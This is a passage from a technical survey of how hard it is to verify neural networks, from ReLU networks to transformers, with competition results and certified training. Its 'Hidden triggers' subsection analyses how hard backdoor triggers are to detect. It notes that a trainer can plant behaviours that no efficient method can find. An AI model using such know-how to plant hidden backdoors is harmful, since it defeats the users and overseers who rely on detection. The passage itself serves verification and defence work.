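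This proof needs a large margin. If the two cases differed by a single clause, the combined noise of thousands of weights would soon exceed the difference. Soltanalian tested a proof-based check that, when it succeeds, guarantees that noise leaves the answer unchanged. In networks where only one block of clauses carried the difference, the noise level at which the check succeeded half the time fell from about 0.001 to 0.000008 as the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128. That level hardly changed when every block contributed to the margin.

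The theorem's starting networks are the worst an adversary could choose, so the theorem doesn't predict how hard a typical trained network is to verify. Soltanalian also lists restrictions under which the theorem doesn't rule out fast verification, including monotonicity, a fixed number of inputs and a limit on the number of units that can switch.

### Linear networks and units that never switch

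If a network has no ReLUs or other nonlinear units, its layers combine into one linear function, and the formulas for linear models give its exact robustness. A ReLU network can also be linear within a small ball of inputs. A unit is stable if it stays active, or stays inactive, for every input in the ball, and it then acts as a linear function there. If quickly computed bounds show that all but $k$ units are stable, a verifier needs to solve at most $2^k$ linear programs. If 10 of a network's 300 units are unstable, that means at most 1,024 linear programs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reports that the number of unstable units determines how complete solvers perform in practice.

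A limit on the number of unstable units is a joint restriction on the network and the ball of inputs. A larger radius ε usually makes more units unstable, so the same network can be easy to verify for small input changes and hard for larger ones.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. One way to guarantee this is to allow no negative weights. If a feature should lower the output, as existing debt should lower a credit score, a developer can feed in its negative.

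Monotone networks are easy to verify in an L-infinity ball. The ball is a box, so one corner has every feature at its lowest value and the opposite corner has every feature at its highest. The output is smallest at the first corner and largest at the second, so two runs give exact bounds on the output, however many layers and units the network has.

The method fails for an L1 ball, where dividing the budget among the features can be as hard as the subset-sum problem, as it is for boosted trees. For each number $a$, take one feature $x$ and compute

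$$2\max(0,\ x - \tfrac{a}{2}) - 2\max(0,\ x - a).$$

This function is 0 up to $a/2$, rises to $a$ at $x = a$ and stays there, so it is monotone despite the negative weight. Moving a feature from 0 increases the output by at most the distance the feature moves, with equality only if that distance is 0 or exactly $a$. If the network adds up these functions and the budget is $T$, the output can reach $T$ if and only if some of the numbers $a$ add up to $T$.

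### Convex networks

A ReLU network is input-convex if no weight after the first layer is negative. Its output is then a convex function of its input, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. First-layer weights can have either sign, so an input-convex network doesn't have to be monotone.

A single linear program finds the exact minimum output of an input-convex network over a box. The program replaces each equation $y = \max(0, z)$ with the two inequalities $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$. For most networks this is only a relaxation, because raising $y$ above $\max(0, z)$ can lower the output through a negative weight in a later layer. An input-convex network has no such weights, so raising $y$ can never lower the output, and the smallest output that satisfies the inequalities is one the network produces.

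By contrast, finding the maximum output of an input-convex network over a box is NP-hard. The max-cut network from the previous section, which adds up $|x_i - x_j|$ over a graph's links, is input-convex because all its output weights are 1. Its maximum is the size of the graph's largest cut, which is NP-hard to find. For a triangle, the minimum is 0, when all three inputs are equal, and the maximum is 2, when one input differs from the other two by 1.

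One decision is therefore easier to verify than the other. Suppose an input-convex network raises an alarm when its output exceeds a threshold. A developer can quickly prove that no small change to a given input silences the alarm, because this needs only a lower bound on the output. Proving that no small change sets off a false alarm is coNP-complete in the worst case, because it needs an upper bound.

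Upper bounds on the output of an input-convex network are easy to verify in an L1 ball, because a convex function on a body with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, and an L1 ball has only $2d$ corners. For an image with 784 pixels, 1,568 runs of the network are enough to find the maximum, provided that the ball stays within the permitted range of brightness. Froese and colleagues find that the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network is also easier to compute under L1. Their method takes polynomial time when changes are measured by L1, because it solves only $2d$ linear programs, but it needs $2^d$ for L-infinity. By contrast, monotone networks are easy to verify under L-infinity and hard under L1.

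A developer who wants a convex network has to restrict the signs of its weights to make it convex, because convexity is hard to recognise in a finished network. Froese and colleagues show that a program can quickly check whether a network with one hidden layer computes a convex function, but that this check is hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, every weight and every unit's output is +1 or −1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold, and −1 otherwise. If the network's inputs are also +1 or −1, verification involves no real numbers, and a program can translate the whole network into a logical formula for a satisfiability solver.

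Verifying a binarised network can still be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, at least if units can leave some inputs unread. Let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. For the clause "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", a unit computes $x + y - z$. This is −3 if the clause fails and at least −1 if it holds, so a threshold of −1 makes the unit output +1 exactly when the clause holds. A final unit adds up the outputs for all $m$ clauses and has a threshold of $m$, so the network outputs +1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Fractional inputs can't cause false solutions here, which makes the proof simpler than the one for ReLU networks. Compiling a binarised network into a decision diagram can make later checks fast, but the diagram may be exponentially larger than the network.

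### The restrictions compared

The table refers to exact verification in an L-infinity ball or another region given by linear inequalities, except where it says otherwise.

| Restriction | Effect on the violation question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Still NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Sparse connections and small weights | Still NP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
| Four units per layer and one input | Still NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
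| One unit per layer and one input | Polynomial | Bournez and colleagues |
| Fixed numbers of inputs and layers | Polynomial, with an exponent that grows with both | Froese and colleagues |
| Approximate maximum instead of exact | NP-hard within any factor | Froese and colleagues |
| Smooth units, six per layer, with a tolerance | Still NP-complete | *Iterated Narrow Networks* |
| Small random noise on all weights | No general polynomial-time method, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently | Soltanalian |
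| No nonlinear units | An exact formula | Formula for linear models |
| At most $k$ unstable units | At most $2^k$ linear programs | Listing the activation patterns |
| Monotone | Two runs of the network; NP-hard for L1 balls | Corner argument; subset-sum |
| Input-convex, lower bound on the output | One linear program | Signs of the weights |
| Input-convex, upper bound on the output | NP-complete; $2d$ runs of the network for L1 balls | Max-cut network in Soltanalian; corner argument |
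| Binarised | Still NP-complete | Translation from 3-SAT |

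## Harder properties and more powerful architectures

An activation pattern is short evidence that a ReLU network breaks a property, so the violation questions in the last two sections stay within NP for ReLU networks of any size. This stops being true if the property is more complicated, the weights are uncertain, or the model is more powerful than a ReLU network that runs once.

### Properties as sentences with quantifiers

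Robustness can be written as the logical sentence "for all inputs in the ball, the decision is the same." Wurm classifies properties by writing them as sentences of this kind. Each ReLU adds a short formula, so the sentence is about as long as the network's description. The sentence multiplies unknowns only by fixed weights, so Sontag's 1985 theorem on the addition of real numbers limits how hard the property can be. A sentence whose quantifiers are all "there is" belongs to NP, and one whose quantifiers are all "for all" belongs to coNP. Each switch between the two kinds of quantifier raises the level in the polynomial hierarchy by one.

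Only switches matter, so a property may compare two inputs without becoming harder in this sense. Wurm shows that three properties of this kind are coNP-complete for ReLU networks:

- Monotonicity, here in a single feature, is a rule that regulators impose on credit scores and insurance prices.
- Counterfactual fairness is the fairness property from the first section, applied to a single protected feature.
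- Non-interference requires that the output does not depend on private inputs at all.

To prove that monotonicity is hard to check, Wurm turns a 3-SAT formula into a network $g$ with outputs between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $g$ is 0 everywhere, and otherwise it reaches 1 somewhere. Wurm then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and a unit that outputs $\max(0, g(z) - t)$. If $g(z) = 0.8$ for some input $z$, raising $t$ from 0 to 0.8 lowers the output from 0.8 to 0, so the network isn't monotone in $t$. If $g$ is always 0, so is the output. The network is therefore monotone in $t$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A developer who allows only non-negative weights, as in the previous section, doesn't need to run this check.

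Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks, because the slightest influence of a private input violates it. Allowing the outputs to differ by up to some δ solves this and keeps the property in coNP. Wurm also considers a property that compares two groups, such as people who were in the training data and people who were not. It requires that for every input from either group, there is an input from the other with almost the same output. Because this requirement switches from "for every" to "there is", the property is at most at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Whether it is that hard is an open problem.

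### Hidden triggers

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels that forces a particular decision. A trigger exists if some pattern makes the network reach that decision on every image containing it. Wurm proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the position of the patch is known and each pixel in it takes one of finitely many values.

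A pattern is a trigger only if it works on every image, so finding one image on which it works proves very little. Verifying that a given pattern works on every image is already coNP-complete, and someone who suspects a trigger has to find the pattern first. A patch of 5 × 5 black or white pixels has $2^{25}$ possible patterns, about 34 million. For a single decision tree, checking one pattern is easy, so trigger detection is only NP-complete.

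A small formula shows how the proof works:

$$(u \lor v) \land (u \lor \lnot v)$$

The trigger fixes $u$ and leaves $v$ free. The network counts the clauses that hold and makes the target decision if the count is below 1.5. With $u$ off, exactly one clause holds whatever $v$ is, so "$u$ off" is a trigger. With $u$ on, both clauses hold, so "$u$ on" is not a trigger. In general, a trigger exists if and only if some setting of the $u$ variables makes the formula unsatisfiable whatever the $v$ variables are. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard complete problem for the second level.

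Therefore, no method can settle every case with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its lower levels, which most complexity theorists doubt. Existing scanners search heuristically for candidate triggers and then test them. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can deliberately plant some behaviours that no efficient method can detect.

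The proof fails if trigger pixels can take any real value. Wurm's network treats both "$u$" and "not $u$" as false when $u$ is ½, so this value can act as a trigger when neither 0 nor 1 does. It is not known whether the real-valued problem is as hard. Wurm suggests that such in-between values may explain why scanners that treat pixels as continuous often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but the only evidence for this is one artificial formula. An in-between pattern is still dangerous if an attacker can produce it.

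### Uncertain weights

Weights can change after training, because faults flip bits in memory and analogue chips store each weight only approximately. A developer may want to know whether some weights within the tolerance and some input together break the property. This question uses only existential quantifiers, but Sontag's theorem does not cover it because the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown values.

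Suppose two successive layers have no ReLUs and share a weight θ, which can take any value between 1 and 2. An input of 1 gives an output of θ². If the property forbids an output of exactly 2, the only weight that violates it is √2, which can't be written as a fraction. When the weights are fixed rational numbers, any violation has an example input that can be written as a short fraction.

With enough such products, a network can represent any system of polynomial equations. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Problems complete for it are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and an algorithm can solve them with polynomial memory.

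Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for this theory even if every unit outputs only its weighted sum. With fixed weights, such networks are linear and easy to verify. Equations of the forms $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$ are enough to encode every polynomial system, so the proof only has to express these two forms. The property can state the sums directly. For a product, the network multiplies a constant input of 1 and the value $a$ by the same uncertain weight $q$. The property requires the first result to equal $b$ and the second to equal 1, so $ab = 1$.

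The problem stays hard even if the hardware tolerances shrink as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights. The proof needs weights that appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional layers of image classifiers. Wurm leaves open what happens if each weight appears only once, or if only one weight is uncertain. The proof also treats weights as real numbers. In digital memory each weight has finitely many possible values, so a list of the faulty weights and an activation pattern together give short evidence, which puts the problem back in NP.

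| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input break the property? | There is | NP-complete |
| Is the network monotone, fair or independent of private inputs? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Does a trigger from a finite alphabet exist? | There is, for all | Complete for the second level |
| Can a small change flip the decision on every input? | For all, there is | At most the second level |
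| Can uncertain weights and some input break the property? | There is, with products of unknowns | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

### Finite-precision arithmetic

Computers round numbers, so a proof about a network with exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) find that the violation question is still NP-complete for networks that compute with a fixed number of bits. It is in NP because an input has only a few bits per feature, so a violating input is itself short evidence of the violation. It remains NP-hard because a reduction from 3-SAT needs only weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which low-precision arithmetic represents exactly.

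Alsmann and colleagues explain that an earlier paper's result, which many readers had taken to show that rounding makes verification harder, at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, depends on two assumptions besides rounding. The property must be able to refer to individual bits, and the number of bits must be part of the problem and written as an ordinary number. Specifying 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits, but writing out an input value of that length takes a million bits, so an input that violates the property can be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

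For fixed-point numbers, the problem is then PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can guess the input one bit at a time, starting with the last, and remember only the carries, as in column addition. Floating-point numbers have to be lined up before they are added, which may require remembering exponentially many bits, so the best known upper bound is NEXP unless the exponent has a fixed width. The NP-completeness result is the relevant one for the formats chips use, which have perhaps 8 to 64 bits.

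### One network applied repeatedly

*Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and four units per layer, whose output becomes its next input. The violation question is whether some starting point ever leads to a forbidden region. Its difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- It is NP-complete if the limit is in unary, which means that a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks to write. The description is then at least as long as the run, and a verifier can replace the loop by one network made of 1,000 copies.
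- It is NEXP-complete if the limit is in binary, where 100 digits are enough to allow $2^{100}$ steps.
- It is undecidable if there is no limit.

The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes one cell of an endless tape at a time. The network stores the cells to the left of the head in one number, and the cell under the head and all those to its right in another. Both numbers are in base 4 and use only two digits, as in the single-input construction of the previous section. Here the digit 1 represents a cell containing 0, and the digit 3 represents a cell containing 1.

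Suppose the left number is 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16, and the right number is 0.13, or 7/16. The cell under the head contains 0. To change it to 1 and move right, the network removes the first digit of the right number, as in the previous section, which leaves 0.3. It then puts a 3 at the front of the left number:

$$\tfrac14\left(3 + \tfrac{13}{16}\right) = \tfrac{61}{64} = 0.331_4$$

Extra digits at the front of the right number record which rule applies next. The third number is working space, and the fourth is an error flag, which is needed because most starting points don't encode a tape. The flag rises above 0 as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0. The forbidden region contains only points with a flag of 0, so invalid starting points can't cause false alarms.

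This construction needs exact arithmetic because every shift multiplies any error by 4. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits and can hold only about 26 cells of the tape. Four such numbers have at most $2^{256}$ combinations, so the loop must eventually repeat a state. With such numbers, the problem is decidable and in PSPACE, because a program could try every starting point while storing only the current state and a step counter. However, $2^{256}$ states are far too many to try in practice.

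Another possible way to avoid this difficulty is to train networks that never increase the distance between two points, which rules out multiplying by 4. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures that this makes the problem easier, but does not prove it.

### Controllers and Lyapunov functions

A neural controller works in a loop of this kind. It receives the state of a vehicle, chooses an action, and then receives the new state. If a ReLU network describes the controller and the vehicle together, verifying one minute of driving at ten decisions per second means verifying 600 copies of that network connected in sequence.

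To verify behaviour over unlimited time, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which plays the role of energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If such a function exists on a region, the system settles at the target as long as it stays in that region. Engineers can therefore check a condition on each state instead of tracking the motion forever. This doesn't contradict undecidability, because no known method always finds such a function.

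Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a ReLU network to be a Lyapunov function and then verify it. They prove that this verification problem is coNP-complete. Their algorithm lists the network's linear regions. Within a region, the function is linear, so it is enough to check that it is positive at the corners. Its slope is also constant there, so the system's motion is the only nonlinear part of the other condition, that the function decreases as the system moves.

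One of their examples is the system

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2,$$

which always settles at zero but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate network with eight ReLUs divides the plane into 16 regions, and the verifier found violations in ten of them. The training algorithm then uses these violations as new examples and tries again. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially.

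### Transformers

Large language models are transformers whose input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each attention layer, every position scores the other positions and collects information from them according to those scores. The basic verification problem is satisfiability, which asks whether there is a sequence that the transformer accepts. If accepting a sequence means misbehaving on it, this is the violation question.

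Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that satisfiability is undecidable for an idealised transformer. Unlike deployed transformers, it accepts input of any length, and its arithmetic becomes more precise as the input gets longer. It attends only to the positions with the highest score, whereas the usual softmax function gives every position some weight. Each token also carries its position $i$ and the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + i$, both of which grow without limit.

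The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which neighbouring tiles must match. The sequence lists the tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Counting rows from 0, each tile in row $i$ comes $i + 1$ places before the tile in the same column of the next row. The transformer uses the position information to find that second tile and check that the two match. It accepts exactly the sequences that describe a correct tiling, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a correct tiling exists.

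Verification can be undecidable for softmax transformers too. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers with two attention layers and no position information. Such a transformer can accept exactly the sequences whose token counts satisfy a given polynomial equation. With $x$ copies of one token and $y$ of another, the equation could be $x^2 - 2y^2 = 1$, which holds for $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any sequence therefore means deciding whether the equation has a whole-number solution. That is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. This proof, too, relies on inputs of unlimited length and precision that grows with the input.

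With a fixed number of bits, satisfiability becomes decidable because a transformer can then distinguish only finitely many situations, so a very long input contains stretches that can be removed without changing the output. But Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is still NEXP-hard if the position information can take any form.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, find that satisfiability is even harder for transformers in which each position attends to a single other position. The problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is known to be larger than PSPACE, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. The result holds with fixed precision.

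The proof uses sequences of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010c. At each separator, the transformer attends to the nearest earlier separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. With $n$-digit numbers, a complete row has $2^n$ blocks, which can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Each later row holds the tape after one more step, and the transformer compares each block with the block of the same number in the previous row. A machine with that much tape can count to $2^{2^n}$ before it accepts. For $n = 10$, the shortest accepted sequence has more than $10^{308}$ tokens. The choice of the nearest match matters, because Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP if every position attends to the earliest match instead.

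State space models, an alternative to transformers, process a sequence one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that satisfiability is undecidable for these models in general. With a fixed number of bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, provided that the description is at least as long as the number of bits. It is in PSPACE because a verifier can guess the input one token at a time and store only the current state.

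An undecidable class can still contain many easy cases. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a small language for counting tokens that captures much of what transformers can learn. One C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals agree at the end. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts a trivial set of sequences. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless translate these programs into a language for embedded systems, for which good verifiers exist, and their tool learns and verifies each benchmark in at most 300 seconds. Their programs have only a handful of rules, so these results are little evidence about language models with billions of weights.

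### What applies to deployed models

| Model | No limit, idealised arithmetic | Limit in unary | Limit in binary | No limit, fixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ReLU network | Undecidable | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | In PSPACE |
| State space model | Undecidable | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer | Undecidable | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Decidable; NEXP-hard or EXPSPACE-complete for the types above |

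The limit is on steps for the repeated network and on input length for the other two.

A deployed transformer has a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits, so none of the undecidability results apply to it. A program could in principle run the model on every input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per input allow about $10^{4699}$ inputs.

The unary column fits such a model best, because the model's longest input is usually much shorter than its list of weights. A single bad input is therefore short evidence of a violation, as it is for a ReLU network. The harder classes in the table apply when an input or a run can be exponentially longer than the model's description. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back runs in a loop, so its verifier also needs a limit on the number of steps.

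Trigger detection remains at the second level for deployed models, because pixels and tokens come from finite alphabets and the numbers in Wurm's proof are simple enough for low-precision arithmetic.

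## How far practical network verifiers get

Practical verifiers start with bounds on a network's output that are quick to compute, and divide the problem into cases only if those bounds are too loose to settle it. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but many trained networks need only a few.

### Interval bounds

A network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 1. The simplest way to bound the output is to compute an interval for each unit and combine the intervals layer by layer. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so this method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound is twice the true maximum because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, which means they are never active together.

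Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but their errors build up with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of several digit classifiers. The final bounds changed by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

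### Linear bounds

A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of its input instead of by fixed numbers. If a unit's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the unit's graph. Only unstable units need this approximation.

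In the |x| network, the upper bounds on the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel, so the bounds add up to 1, the exact maximum. For the lower bound, equal slopes give 0, the exact minimum, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1. CROWN, a widely used method, traces linear bounds back from the output to the input, and its successor α-CROWN also optimises the slopes to tighten the bounds.

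Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose a network adds the outputs of

$$A = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad B = \max(0, x_1 - x_2),$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of $A + B$ is 2. Interval bounds give 4. The linear upper bounds are $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$, which add up to $x_1 + 2$, so they give 3.

### Branch and bound

An upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove that this output never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound solves this by choosing an unstable unit, splitting into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and recomputing the bounds for each. It keeps splitting until every case is settled.

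| Case | Upper bound on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | Split on $A$ |
| $A$ inactive | 2 | Settled |
| $A$ active | 3 | Split on $B$ |
| $A$ active, $B$ active | 2 | Settled |
| $A$ active, $B$ inactive | 2 | Settled |

The proof needs only three final cases, although two units have four combinations. In larger networks, the method can avoid vastly more cases. It is also complete, because a case with every unit fixed is a linear program.

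Older verifiers solved a linear program for every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that β-CROWN instead includes conditions such as "this unit is active" when it calculates the bounds, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. For networks with few inputs, splitting the range of an input often works better than splitting on a unit.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially. If the bounds stay too loose to settle a case until $k$ units are fixed, there may be $2^k$ cases, and a computer a thousand times faster could go only about ten splits deeper in the same time. Tighter bounds help more because they can settle a case before the verifier splits it.

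### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues described a "convex relaxation barrier" that limits methods that relax each unit separately. They used a great deal of computation to find the best possible relaxation of this kind for a range of networks, and it was not much better than the fast methods. A large gap remained between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break.

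The example above shows where the gap comes from. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the separate bounds allow $A$ and $B$ both to be 1.5, although the real network gives 1 for each. No separate bound on $A$ or $B$ can rule this out, because each unit does reach such values at other inputs. A joint bound can:

$$A + B \le x_1 + 1.$$

This inequality holds for every allowed input and gives the exact maximum of 2 without any splitting. It is called a cutting plane because it cuts off impossible combinations that the relaxation allowed.

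The barrier therefore doesn't apply to methods that consider several units together, but there are exponentially many possible groups of units. BICCOS, an extension of the verifier α,β-CROWN, derives cutting planes from combinations of unit states that the search has already ruled out. NeuralSAT also records impossible combinations so that it can skip other cases containing them, a technique borrowed from satisfiability solvers. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* describes a method that bounds groups of units with shapes that preserve some of the dependence between the units.

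### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

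The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. Time limits are per problem, and those for VGG16 and the flight controller are averages.

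| Problem set | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a flight controller | 275 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet images (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
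| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Katz and colleagues used the same aircraft networks to test Reluplex in 2017. Verification then took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit, many of them in a few seconds.

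Another set consists of 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into ReLU networks much as in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 problems. Formulas of this size are usually easy for satisfiability solvers too.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The flight-controller network has 275 parameters, but only two of the 13 tools proved any of its properties. VGG16 has 138 million, and four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. The size of the input region also matters. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change.

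Some problems don't need branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, searches for a violation and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It solved 149 of 150 malware classifier problems, but only 92 of 186 aircraft problems.

The overall figure of 94% is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because the proposers chose the problems to test the tools. For CIFAR-100, for example, they left out images that CROWN could verify on its own, which made the set harder. Other sets may be easier than typical applications.

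### Wrong answers

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94 and a new tool called Agate gave 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than calling an unsafe network safe. Agate's developer blames its result on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

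The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool wrongly reports that a network is safe, they find out only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The proposers had already removed the images they could find an attack for, so the competition results don't show whether ACT's other 77 answers are right.

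One problem set tests for such errors with networks that have hidden counterexamples, which ordinary attacks tend to miss. The winner gave its only incorrect answer on this set, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its incorrect answers there. In the longer term, the organisers want every "safe" answer to come with a proof that another program can check, which could reveal a bug in the verifier.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

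Developers can also use a verifier's analysis during training to guide a network's weights towards the required property (Singh, 2025). In certified training, the developer computes a bound on the worst error within a ball around each training example, often with intervals, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but this training favours networks for which they are tight.

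This reduces the networks' accuracy. The table shows six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with a recent method for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues describe them as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and ε (L-infinity) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
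|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks with ordinary training easily exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Guarding against changes of eight brightness levels lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and the proofs of robustness still cover only about a third of the test images.

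At ε = 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may be more robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, depending on the unsettled images, while the standard network's is between 66% and 73%. Better verifiers could therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the network.

Another way to make verification easier is to train for stable ReLUs, by penalising unstable units, which leaves fewer to split on. A tool called ReluSplitter does the opposite to create harder test problems: it makes stable units unstable without changing the network's function. For example, a unit whose weighted sum $z$ always lies between 2 and 6 is stable and outputs $z$. Two unstable units can produce the same output:

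$$z = 4 + \max(0, z - 4) - \max(0, 4 - z).$$

So two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee without any analysis of the network's units. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability at least $p > \tfrac12$, no change with an L2 size below

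$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers every change of up to 2/255 per value. On an image with 150,528 values, it doesn't even cover changes of 1/255, because small changes to so many values add up to a larger L2 distance.

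The method works for very large networks because it only has to run them, but each answer may take thousands of runs. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because $p$ is estimated from random samples.

### Language models

The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Memory is one obstacle to verifying networks of this size. For a single hidden layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 4 GB for the weights and 27 GB to compute linear bounds for a batch of inputs. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but made the bounds looser in deeper networks.

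Attention is another obstacle because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on a product can be loose. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. The transformers in the competition are still tiny, with two or three layers each.

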